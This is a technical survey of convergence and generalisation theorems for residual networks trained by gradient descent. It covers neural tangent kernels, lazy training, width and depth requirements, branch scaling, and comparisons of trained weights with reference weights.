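# Learning guarantees for residual networks trained by gradient descent, and the comparison of trained weights with reference weights

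## Residual networks, gradient descent and the idea of reference weights

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network in which a layer adds its output to its input, so the layer only has to learn a correction. It is trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. The error is a complicated function of the weights, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck in many places, but it usually works. Since 2018, a series of theorems has partly explained why. A typical theorem fixes a type of network, a way of drawing the starting weights and a step size, and shows that gradient descent then reaches low error with high probability.

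Many of the proofs track how far the weights have moved from their random initialization, or how far they are from reference weights, which are another set of weights that would perform the task well. The proof shows that the reference weights exist, but the training algorithm never uses them. Even where the trained weights are described as "close to the reference weights", the proofs do not show that training converges to them, and in general it does not.

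### Residual layers and ReLU

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual block. Leaving out constant terms, it is

$$y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x, \qquad \mathcal{F}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x),$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the block, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The "$+\,x$" is the skip connection. It adds no weights.

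The paper that introduced residual networks addressed a problem with training deeper networks. On the ImageNet picture-classification task, an ordinary network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18 (28.54% against 27.94%). Overfitting was not the cause, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images. A 34-layer network can copy the 18-layer one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so weights at least as good must exist, but training failed to find them. With skip connections, a block passes its input through when its weights are zero. The 34-layer residual network reached an error of 25.03%, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one.

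The theorems apply to simpler versions of this design. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, put a skip connection around each layer after the first. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, use a three-layer network with a single skip connection.

The most common activation is ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max\{z, 0\}$, which acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU neuron is "on" for a given input if the number entering it is positive, and "off" otherwise. The record of which neurons are on is the activation pattern. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, then

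$$\sigma(Wx) = D\,W x.$$

The proofs rely heavily on this identity. Once the pattern $D$ is known, the layer is a product of matrices, and its only nonlinearity comes from how $D$ changes with the weights or the input. Du and colleagues avoid the sharp on/off switch by assuming a smooth activation such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$.

### The random start and the training steps

In random Gaussian initialisation, every entry of a weight matrix is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance has to suit the width $m$, the number of neurons in a hidden layer, or the signal would grow or shrink as it passes through the network. Some papers use a variance of order $1/m$, while others use variance 1 and divide by $\sqrt{m}$ in the formula for the layer. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) points out that the two conventions allow the same functions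 but scale the derivatives differently, so how far the weights move is not directly comparable between papers that use different conventions.

It helps to write a trained matrix as $W^{(0)} + W$, where $W^{(0)}$ holds the initial weights and the increment $W$ holds everything that training has added. The increment starts at zero. With $\theta$ standing for all the weights together and $L$ for the average loss on the training examples, gradient descent repeats

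$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient by the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or on a small batch. Some proofs also use gradient flow, the continuous path that results when the step size shrinks to zero.

To say how big an increment is, the proofs use two norms. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Take

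$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9+0+16+25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. For the spectral norm, compute

$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 45 and 5. The spectral norm is the square root of the larger one, $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, and the vector $(1,1)$ is stretched by exactly that factor.

The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, but it can be far smaller. For example, the $m \times m$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt{m}$. The spectral norm limits the effect an increment can have on a single input. The Frobenius norm measures ordinary straight-line distance when a matrix's entries are listed as one long vector, and gradient descent is easiest to analyse using this distance. Allen-Zhu and Li prove facts about all increments whose spectral norm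 is below a limit, and then show that training keeps the Frobenius norm, and therefore the spectral norm, below that limit.

### Low training error, low population risk, small gap

People use the phrase "learning guarantee" for at least three different promises. Let $\ell$ measure the error of one prediction, for instance its squared distance from the correct label. For a predictor $f$ and $N$ training examples drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the training error and the population risk are

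$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\ell(f(x), y).$$

A theorem may guarantee a small training error $\hat{R}$, a small population risk $R$, or a small gap $R - \hat{R}$. A lookup table that stores every training label and answers zero elsewhere has no training error, but its population risk may be very high. A predictor that gives the same answer for every input has almost no gap, because it is about equally bad on training data and new data. Users want low population risk, which follows from low training error and a small gap together, but not from either alone.

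Du and colleagues prove only that the training loss goes to zero. Their theorem holds for any labels of bounded size, including random ones, and no predictor can do well on fresh data with random labels, so the theorem by itself implies nothing about population risk. Allen-Zhu and Li bound the population risk directly. Their version of SGD draws a fresh example from $\mathcal{D}$ at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

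Allen-Zhu and Li use "generalization error" to mean the population risk, while other authors use it for the gap between the population risk and the training error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call the population risk the test error. They define the excess risk as the test error minus the Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible predictor and is due entirely to noise.

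### Sample complexity and the agnostic setting

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy. The Tel Aviv University course notes *Lecture 2* give the standard definition, which writes this number as $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ (this $m$ is not the width). With more than $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples, the method returns a predictor with error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee must hold for every distribution of inputs, which is a strong requirement. Much earlier theory of neural networks assumed Gaussian inputs, which photographs do not resemble.

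Earlier risk bounds for two-layer ReLU networks are of order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the sample size and $\gamma$ describes how cleanly the classes separate. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) aims to achieve $1/(\gamma^2 N)$ for deep ones. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times more data at the older rate and ten times more at the newer one.

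The definition in *Lecture 2* also assumes that some function in the target class, the set of functions that the theorem covers, gives every label correctly. Real labels contain mistakes, and the truth may lie outside the class. The agnostic setting drops the assumption. It writes OPT for the population risk of the best function in the target class, and measures the learner against that. Allen-Zhu and Li set the goal as a population risk of

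$$O(\mathrm{OPT}) + \varepsilon,$$

where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The constant matters more than it seems to. If OPT is 0.05 and the constant is 4, the guarantee stops at 0.2 however many examples there are. If some function in the class fits perfectly, OPT is zero and the problem disappears.

The trained network need not belong to the target class, a setting called improper learning. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li train a wide ReLU network to approximate functions built from smaller networks with smooth activations.

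### Kernel methods and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/h}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel method predicts by taking a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, K(x, x_n).$$

The only unknowns are the $N$ numbers $w_n$, and finding them is usually a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. Theorists like kernels because both the training and the error on new data are well understood. But kernel methods are rigid. A kernel method is equivalent to linear regression on a list of features of the input, and the choice of kernel fixes those features before training begins.

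Jacot and colleagues found a kernel inside the training of a neural network. For a network $f$ with a single output and weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The NTK $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how strongly correcting the output at $x'$ changes the output at $x$. One small SGD step on an example $(x', y')$ with loss $\tfrac12 (f(x')-y')^2$ changes each weight $\theta_p$ by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\partial f(x')/\partial\theta_p$. To first order, this changes the output at $x$ by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\Theta(x,x')$.

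In a network of ordinary size, this kernel is random at the start because the weights are random, and it changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays there throughout training. An infinitely wide network then trains exactly like a kernel method. Their proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activations and a finite training time. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how later work extended the approximation to population risk, so that one can study the kernel method's risk instead of the risk of a very wide network.

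### What the proofs compare

The simplest comparison is between the trained network and the same network at its random start. For ReLU networks, this means checking how much training changes the activation pattern, that is, which neurons are on for each input. If a neuron receives 0.8 for some input at the start and training changes this by $-0.1$, the neuron stays on, but one that started at 0.05 would switch off. When training moves every neuron only a little, only those that started near zero can flip, so few do. Facts that probability theory supplies about the random network then carry over to the trained one, and a proof that works this way is called a coupling argument.

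Jacot and colleagues explain how a network can learn while its neurons barely move. As the width grows, each hidden neuron changes less, but there are more neurons, and their combined change remains large enough for the network to learn.

Another comparison sets the real training run beside a simpler one. Replace the network by its linear approximation at the initial weights $\theta_0$,

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \theta-\theta_0,\; \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\rangle,$$

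and train that from the same start. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when the two paths stay close until the end. They show that this has less to do with neural networks than with scale. Take almost any smooth model whose output is zero at the start, and multiply the output by a large factor $s$. Over a fixed training time, with time suitably rescaled, the weights then travel a distance of order $1/s$, while the real path and the linear path separate by only $1/s^2$.

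Misiakiewicz and Montanari stress that, under suitable conditions, the two models agree at a random test point as well as on the training data. This makes the comparison unusually strong, since the population risk of the linear model carries over to the network. But the network then does no better than a kernel method. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks lose accuracy when forced into lazy training, so lazy training probably does not explain why those networks work well in practice.

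The comparison with reference weights requires less. Let $W^*$ be an increment that would make the network fit the target well. The proof tracks the distance $\|W_t - W^*\|_F$ from step to step. Roughly speaking, while the network's error is large, a small gradient step reduces this distance on average. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the error cannot stay large for long (the calculation is in the second half of the three-layer proof). The conclusion is only about the error and does not establish where the weights end up.

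A toy case shows why. Let the network's output be $w_1 + w_2$, let the target be 1, and start at $(0,0)$ with loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. The loss always has equal derivatives in $w_1$ and $w_2$, so gradient descent moves along the diagonal and ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with no error. The distance to the reference $(1,0)$ falls from 1 to about 0.71. The distance to $(3,-2)$, which also fits perfectly, falls from about 3.61 to 3.54. Training brings the weights closer to both references but reaches neither, and it could not converge to both.

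Allen-Zhu and Li give an example in which good weights exist but SGD did not find them. They use two-layer networks, and the label is the product of six input coordinates, rescaled to be $+1$ or $-1$. For every input dimension $d \geq 6$, there are weights with a small Frobenius norm and a mean squared error of at most 0.12. They construct these weights by training a small network on six coordinates and padding the result with zeros. They then ran SGD from a random start with $d = 40$ and 5,000 examples, trying widths from 200 to 100,000 and many learning rates. The best test error was 0.69. With $d = 100$ and 50,000 examples it was 0.98, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The experiment does not contradict the three-layer theorem, because these networks have no skip connection and their target is harder than the ones in that theorem. It does show that a proof that small, accurate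 weights exist is not enough to conclude that SGD will find them.

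## Deep residual networks that stay near their random start

The earliest proofs that gradient descent finds good weights for deep residual networks rely on width. Du and colleagues make every layer so wide that very small changes to the weights are enough to fit all the training examples. The weights stay near their random start throughout training, and in that region the training loss behaves much like that of a linear model.

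Their network has $H$ layers of width $m$. For an input $x$ of length 1 it computes

$$x^{(1)} = \sqrt{\tfrac{c_\sigma}{m}}\;\sigma(W^{(1)}x), \qquad x^{(h)} = x^{(h-1)} + \frac{c_{\mathrm{res}}}{H\sqrt{m}}\;\sigma(W^{(h)}x^{(h-1)}) \quad (2 \le h \le H),$$

and the output is $a^\top x^{(H)}$. The constant $c_\sigma$ keeps the signal at a sensible size, and $c_{\mathrm{res}}$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Every entry of the matrices $W^{(h)}$ and of the output vector $a$ starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and gradient descent trains all of them on the squared loss. The factor $1/H$ makes each layer's correction smaller as the network gets deeper. Much of the result depends on it.

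### The Gram matrix and the loop

Let $u(k)$ be the list of the network's $N$ predictions on the training inputs after $k$ steps, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The Gram matrix $G(k)$ is the $N \times N$ matrix with entries

$$G_{ij}(k) = \left\langle \frac{\partial u_i(k)}{\partial \theta},\, \frac{\partial u_j(k)}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle.$$

It is the neural tangent kernel of the current network, evaluated at every pair of training inputs. One step of gradient descent changes the errors according to

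$$y - u(k+1) \approx (I - \eta\, G(k))\,(y - u(k)),$$

with a correction of order $\eta^2$ that a small step size makes harmless.

A case with two training inputs shows what the eigenvalues do. Suppose that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which means that the network treats the two inputs as very similar. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. With $\eta = 0.5$, each step multiplies the part of the error that the two inputs share by 0.05, so it vanishes almost at once. Each step multiplies the difference between the two errors by 0.95, and after 50 steps about 8% of it remains. If the inputs were identical, every entry of $G$ would be 1, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0, and the difference would never shrink. That is as it should be, since no function can give one input two different labels. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the guaranteed speed of training, and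 the proof has to keep it away from zero.

The matrix $G$ is a sum of $H+1$ matrices, one for each set of weights. None of them has a negative eigenvalue, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them also holds for $G$. Du and colleagues use only $G^{(H)}$, the matrix for the last hidden layer. As the width grows, its value at the random start, $G^{(H)}(0)$, approaches a matrix $K^{(H)}$ that depends on the inputs, the architecture and the activation but not on the random draw. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of $K^{(H)}$ is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of $G^{(H)}(0)$ is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ with high probability.

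The rest of the proof is an induction over training steps. Suppose that up to step $k$ the error has shrunk geometrically:

$$\|y-u(k)\|^2 \le \left(1-\tfrac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\right)^{k}\|y-u(0)\|^2 .$$

The gradient for each weight matrix is at most $C\sqrt{N}\,\|y-u(k)\|$, where $C$ depends on the architecture. Small errors therefore mean small steps. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series:

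$$\|W^{(h)}(k)-W^{(h)}(0)\|_F \;\le\; \eta\, C\sqrt{N}\sum_{j<k}\|y-u(j)\| \;\le\; \frac{4C\sqrt{N}}{\lambda_0}\,\|y-u(0)\| .$$

The bound no longer depends on the step size or the number of steps, so the weights stay within this distance of their initial values however long training runs.

The distance also does not grow with the width $m$, while the initial matrix has a spectral norm of order $\sqrt m$, so the relative movement is of order $1/\sqrt m$. If $m is large enough, this movement changes $G^{(H)}$ by at most $\tfrac14\lambda_0$ in spectral norm. The smallest eigenvalue of $G^{(H)}$ is then still at least $\tfrac12\lambda_0$, so the error shrinks again at step $k+1$, which completes the induction.

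The bound at each step uses only the bounds from earlier steps, so the argument is not circular. It is a coupling argument in the sense of the introduction, but it compares the trained network with the random initial network itself and uses no reference weights. Earlier proofs for two-layer networks showed that every neuron stays close to its start. For deep networks, Du and colleagues bound only the average movement per neuron, $\|W^{(h)}(k)-W^{(h)}(0)\|_F/\sqrt m$, so the coupling is looser.

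### How wide the network has to be

The leading term of the width requirement for the residual network is

$$m \gtrsim \frac{N^4}{\lambda_0^4\, H^6}.$$

The branch factor enters the matrix $K^{(H)}$ squared, so $\lambda_0$ shrinks like $1/H^2$. Substituting this gives the result as Du and colleagues state it, $m \gtrsim N^4H^2$. The theorem has three more terms, which matter less unless the network has about as many layers as there are training examples. For a plain network without skip connections, the same method requires $m \gtrsim N^4\,2^{O(H)}$.

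These widths are far larger than any in use. ImageNet has about a million training images, so $N^4$ is $10^{24}$. The short forms also treat the part of $\lambda_0$ that depends on the data as a constant, which can understate the required width. Two nearly identical images bring $\lambda_0$ close to zero, and halving it multiplies the required width by 16. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the widths are very large and call the extension to commonly used networks an important open problem. By their account, a concurrent theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song for ReLU networks requires an even larger width, of order $N^{30}H^{30}$, though under different assumptions about the data.

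The theorem is more informative about depth. A finite network's Gram matrix differs slightly from its infinite-width limit, and this discrepancy passes from layer to layer. In a plain network, each layer can multiply it by a constant. If the constant is 2, then 50 layers multiply it by $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, and the first layer has to be accurate enough to absorb that. In the residual network, the skip connection passes the discrepancy on unchanged and the branch adds only a fraction of order $1/H$, so the total factor is

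$$\left(1+O(1/H)\right)^H = O(1).$$

With a constant of 1 inside the bracket, the factor is 2.69 at 50 layers and does not exceed $e \approx 2.72$ at any depth. The same calculation applies to the changes training makes to the weights.

This requires both the skip connection, which contributes the 1 in the bracket, and the scaling of the branch, which makes the other term small. A skip connection with an unscaled branch would multiply the discrepancy by $1+O(1)$ per layer, making its growth exponential in depth again.

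The comparison does not prove that plain networks need exponential width. Du and colleagues note in a footnote that the exponential arises in their analysis and that particular activations with careful initialisation may avoid it. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's bound is polynomial in depth for plain networks too.

### How much the branch can contribute

The factor $1/H$ is cautious. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Theory of Learning Over-parameterized ResNet*, asked how large the branch can be before training fails. Their layers have the form

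$$x^{(h)} = \sigma\!\left(x^{(h-1)} + \beta\, W^{(h)}x^{(h-1)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU, the entries of $W^{(h)}$ start with variance $2/m$, and $\beta$ is the branch factor. The answer is about $1/\sqrt H$.

The obvious way to bound the signal treats every layer as if it stretched its input as much as possible. For $\beta = 1/\sqrt H$ this gives a factor of roughly $(1+1/\sqrt H)^H$, which for 100 layers is $1.1^{100}$, about 13,800. But the random matrices of different layers are independent, and their worst directions do not line up. For a given vector $v$ of length 1 entering a layer,

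$$\|v+\beta Wv\|^2 = 1 + 2\beta\langle v, Wv\rangle + \beta^2\|Wv\|^2 .$$

The middle term has mean zero, so its contributions largely cancel over many layers. The last term has mean $2\beta^2$. ReLU never lengthens a vector, so the expected squared length after $H$ layers is at most $(1+2\beta^2)^H$ times its initial value. For $\beta = 1/\sqrt H$, this factor stays below $e^2 \approx 7.4$ at every depth, and a smaller constant in front of $1/\sqrt H$ brings it as close to 1 as needed for the proof. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with high probability for all input vectors at once, using a martingale argument (a way of controlling sums in which each term has mean zero given the terms before it).

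Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches any desired training error when $\beta$ is a little below $1/\sqrt H$. If instead $\beta \ge H^{-1/2+c}$ for some $c>0$, the expected squared length of the last layer's output exceeds $H^{2c}$ before training begins. For this architecture and initialisation, the threshold is therefore sharp up to a logarithmic factor. It need not hold for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, and they leave that case open.

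They also tested the threshold on MNIST, a data set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with networks of width 128 and depths from 3 to 1,000. With $\beta = 1/H$ and $\beta = 1/\sqrt H$, training succeeded at every depth. With $\beta = H^{-1/4}$, the loss exploded at depth 30 and beyond. These results match the predicted threshold, although the theorem does not cover such narrow networks, since its width requirement contains a factor $N^{24}$. The threshold therefore seems to hold at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

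In the same theorem, most of the dependence on depth disappears when $\beta$ is of order $1/H$. The width then needs to be at least $H$ and at least of order $N^{24}$, times factors for the spacing of the inputs and the size of the output, and the number of training steps does not depend on depth. At $\beta \approx 1/\sqrt H$, the width requirement is $N^{24}H^7$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a deep residual network with small $\beta$ can be as easy to train as a two-layer one.

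A less favorable interpretation of this result is that the residual layers may contribute less to the learning as the network gets deeper. The bound on the squared gradient of each residual layer contains the factor $\beta^2$, while the bound for the final, fully connected layer does not. At $\beta = 1/H$, the bounds for all the residual layers add up to about $1/H$ of the bound for the final layer.

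### A kernel that moves slowly

Neural tangent kernel calculations support that reading. *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)* (Li, Luo and Yip, 2020) studies the architecture of Du and colleagues under gradient flow. The network's kernel is a sum of terms from the first layer, the $H-1$ residual layers and the output weights. Each residual layer's term has a factor of $1/H^2$, so together these layers add only about $1/H$ to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Nearly all of that eigenvalue comes from the first layer and the output weights, however deep the network is.

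Li and colleagues use this to reduce the width. They track the part of the kernel that belongs to the output weights, which has no factor $1/H^2$, and they measure how fast it changes. Their tool is the neural tangent hierarchy, which Huang and Yau devised for plain networks. It is an endless chain of differential equations. The kernel $K^{(2)}$, a function of two inputs, determines how fast the errors change. A function $K^{(3)}$ of three inputs determines how fast $K^{(2)}$ changes, and so on:

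$$\partial_t K^{(r)}_t(x_1,\dots,x_r) = -\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N K^{(r+1)}_t(x_1,\dots,x_r,x_j)\,\bigl(f_t(x_j)-y_j\bigr).$$

Up to logarithms, $K^{(r)}$ has size at most $m^{-(r/2-1)}$, which is order 1 for the kernel itself, $1/\sqrt m$ for $K^{(3)}$ and $1/m$ for $K^{(4)}$. Because these bounds shrink as $r$ grows, the chain can stop early, and the convergence proof uses nothing beyond $r=4$. The bound on $K^{(3)}$ implies that the kernel changes at a rate of at most $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms. For the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights, Li and colleagues prove a better bound on this rate, $(1+t)/m$ times logarithms and a constant of order at most $H^2$.

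A rough count shows how this leads to a width. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the output weights' part of the kernel. The training loss decays like $e^{-\lambda t/N}$, so reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a time $T$ of about $(N/\lambda)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In that time each entry of the Gram matrix drifts by at most about $H^2T^2/m$. Changing every entry of an $N\times N$ matrix by some amount shifts its eigenvalues by at most $N$ times that amount, and the shift has to stay below a fraction of $\lambda$. This gives

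$$m \gtrsim \frac{N^3H^2}{\lambda^3}\,\ln^2(1/\varepsilon),$$

which matches the published requirement, apart from a small extra constant in the exponent of $N/\lambda$. The power of $N$ has fallen from four to three. For a million examples that is $10^{18}$ instead of $10^{24}$, so the gain is of theoretical interest only. The width now also grows slowly with the desired accuracy, which the width of Du and colleagues does not.

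### From training loss to test error: a random feature model

None of these theorems bounds the population risk. A guarantee for new data requires an assumption about how the labels are generated and something simpler than a deep network to compare with.

E, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Gradient Descent Algorithm for a Deep Neural Network Model*, compare the network with a random feature model. Such a model applies a fixed layer of random neurons to the input and trains only the weights that combine their outputs. E and colleagues were unable to analyse an ordinary ResNet and studied a modified one. Its layers carry a vector $z^{(l)}$, which a long skip connection ties directly to the input, and a single number $p^{(l)}$, which accumulates the prediction:

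$$z^{(l+1)} = x + C^{(l)}g^{(l)}, \qquad p^{(l+1)} = p^{(l)} + a^{(l)}\!\cdot g^{(l)}, \qquad g^{(l)} = \sigma\!\left(B^{(l)}z^{(l)} + r^{(l)}p^{(l)}\right).$$

At the start, $C^{(l)}$, $a^{(l)}$ and $r^{(l)}$ are zero and only $B^{(l)}$ is random. Every layer then receives the original input, and the network outputs 0. If training changed nothing but the vectors $a^{(l)}$, the output would be

$$\tilde f(x) = \sum_{l} a^{(l)}\!\cdot\sigma\!\left(B^{(l)}_0x\right),$$

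which is exactly a random feature model. The layers of the deep network work side by side, like pieces of one very wide layer.

The proof shows that the inner weights $B^{(l)}$ barely move in the time that the outer weights $a^{(l)}$ and $C^{(l)}$ need to fit the data. The gradient for $B^{(l)}$ contains the outer weights as factors, and these start at zero and stay small. Each $a^{(l)}$ moves by order $1/(\lambda H)$ and each $B^{(l)}$ only by order $1/(\lambda H)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by $N$. The network's output differs from that of the random feature model with the same vectors $a^{(l)}$ by at most order $\lambda^{-3}H^{-3/2}$, at every time $t$ and for every input of length 1.

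This theorem requires large depth, whereas the result of Du and colleagues requires large width. It holds for any width above the input dimension, but the depth must be of order $\lambda^{-3}$, apart from a term with a logarithm. Since $\lambda$ is at most $1/N$ for $N$ training examples, the network needs at least $N^3$ layers, up to a constant, or about a billion layers for a thousand examples.

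For the test error, E and colleagues assume noise-free labels $y = f^*(x)$ from a target of the form

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[a^*(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\right],$$

where $w$ is a random direction and $|a^*(w)|$ never exceeds some number $A \ge 1$. The target is thus an average over infinitely many random neurons, in which no single direction counts for too much. If training stops at time $T = \sqrt N/H$, the population risk is at most of order $A^2/\sqrt N$. Halving this bound takes four times as much data. Beyond the minimum depth that the theorem requires, neither depth nor width appears in it.

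Training stops too early for the network's convergence theorem to show that the training loss is small. Under that theorem, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-H\lambda t/2}$. At the stopping time $T$, the size of the exponent is $\lambda\sqrt N/2$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. With 10,000 examples, the guaranteed fall in the loss is therefore at most half a percent. The proof that the loss is already small at time $T$ uses reference weights instead.

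The assumption on the target implies that good coefficients $a^*$ exist for the random feature model, with length at most $A/\sqrt H$. The loss of this model is convex in its coefficients, and for gradient flow from zero, convexity gives

$$\text{training loss at time } t \;\le\; \text{training loss of } a^* + \frac{\|a^*\|^2}{2t}.$$

At $t = \sqrt N/H$ the last term is at most $A^2/(2\sqrt N)$, which does not involve the eigenvalue $\lambda$. A Gram-matrix bound has to cover the worst labels, including those that point along the slowest eigenvector. A reference with small norm is evidence that the actual labels are easier than the worst case, and it gives a much better bound early in training. The network reaches zero training loss only much later, and the test-error bound does not extend to that time.

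### From training loss to test error: the linear approximation

Frei, Cao and Gu (2019), in *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks*, study a model closer to an ordinary residual network. It has ReLU layers with skip connections, a branch factor of order $1/H$, random Gaussian weights and a fixed output layer. The network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They compare the network with its linear approximation at its initial weights.

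They assume a margin condition on the data. Some function of the form $\int c(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,p(w)\,dw$, where $p$ is the standard Gaussian density and $|c(w)| \le 1$, must have the correct sign and an absolute value of at least $\gamma$ on every possible input. This is close to the assumption of E and colleagues, except that the labels only have to match the function's sign, not its values. Data that a plane through the origin separates with a margin satisfy the condition, but randomly labelled data do not.

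The margin replaces the smallest eigenvalue. It implies that the gradient for the last layer's weights cannot be small while the network classifies badly. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the average of $1/(1+e^{y f(x)})$ over the training examples. This is a smooth stand-in for the classification error, because the term for each misclassified example is at least $\tfrac12$. While the weights stay within Frobenius distance $\tau$ of their start, every step lowers the training loss by at least a constant times $\eta\, m\,\gamma^4\mathcal{E}^2$. The loss starts at a moderate value and cannot fall below zero, so $\mathcal{E}$ must become small at some step.

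To bound the gap between training and test error, Frei and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks within distance $\tau$ of the start. This quantity measures how well the best function in a set can match $N$ random signs. If even the best one matches them poorly, the set is too poor to memorise noise, and training error is a reliable guide to test error. The bound is of order

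$$\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m} \;+\; \tau\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} .$$

The term with $N$ belongs to the linear approximation, and the other term is the largest possible difference between the network and that approximation.

The final requirements follow from making everything as small as the target error $\varepsilon$. Leaving out the margin and logarithms, the conditions are

$$\frac{1}{\tau\sqrt m} \approx \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\tau\sqrt m}{\sqrt N} \approx \varepsilon, \qquad \tau^{4/3}\sqrt m \approx \varepsilon,$$

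for the training error, the complexity of the linear approximation and the approximation error. The training condition gives $\tau\sqrt m \approx 1/\varepsilon$. Inserting this in the middle condition gives $N \approx \varepsilon^{-4}$ examples. Inserting it in the last one gives $\varepsilon^{-4/3}m^{-1/6} \approx \varepsilon$, and therefore $m \approx \varepsilon^{-14}$. For a test error of 10%, that is about 10,000 examples and a width of $10^{14}$, before the powers of $1/\gamma$.

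The exponent 14 comes from two conflicting requirements on $\tau$. The weights have to move far enough to fit the data, but so little that the linear approximation stays accurate, and both are possible only if the network is extremely wide. The guarantee holds for at least one of roughly the first $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, but not necessarily the last.

These requirements grow at most logarithmically with depth, because the branch factor keeps both the signal and the error of the linear approximation bounded at any depth. For comparison, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a sample size of order $4^H\gamma^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ for plain networks, which scales better with $\varepsilon$ but much worse with the depth $H$. At a target error of 1%, and ignoring the margin, the plain-network bound is smaller up to six layers and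 larger from seven layers on. Because both figures are upper bounds and the plain network may need far fewer examples than its bound, Frei and colleagues go too far when they take such comparisons to explain why residual networks are preferable.

### The price of staying close

All of these proofs rely on the weights staying close to their random initial values, which also limits what the network can learn. Near those values, the network behaves like its linear approximation, so it cannot learn better features than it had at the start, and the result is little more than a kernel method.

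E and colleagues write that in their setting the deep network "deteriorates to a random feature model" and generalises no better than one. Du and colleagues likewise note that existing results show gradient descent working only where kernel and random feature methods also work.

A small experiment by E and colleagues illustrates the loss. The target is $f^*(x) = \max(x_1,0)$, which a single ReLU neuron represents exactly if it points along the first coordinate. In a random feature model the neurons have fixed random directions, so the model has to build the function from many neurons that point elsewhere. No bounded $a^*$ represents this target, so the test-error theorem does not cover it. E and colleagues trained ordinary residual networks with one neuron per layer and depths of 2, 10 and 100, alongside versions with frozen inner weights. The deep networks followed their frozen counterparts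 closely and reached zero training error, but their test error levelled off at a positive value as depth increased. With a penalty on the size of the weights, the test error was very small at every depth. A network of this form can therefore represent the target well, but unpenalised gradient descent from this starting point did not find that solution.

E and colleagues note that their results do not rule out other parameter regimes in which gradient descent finds residual networks that generalise better than the random feature version, though finding such regimes is not trivial. Allen-Zhu and Li proved their three-layer theorem to identify such a regime, using targets on which a residual network provably beats kernel methods.

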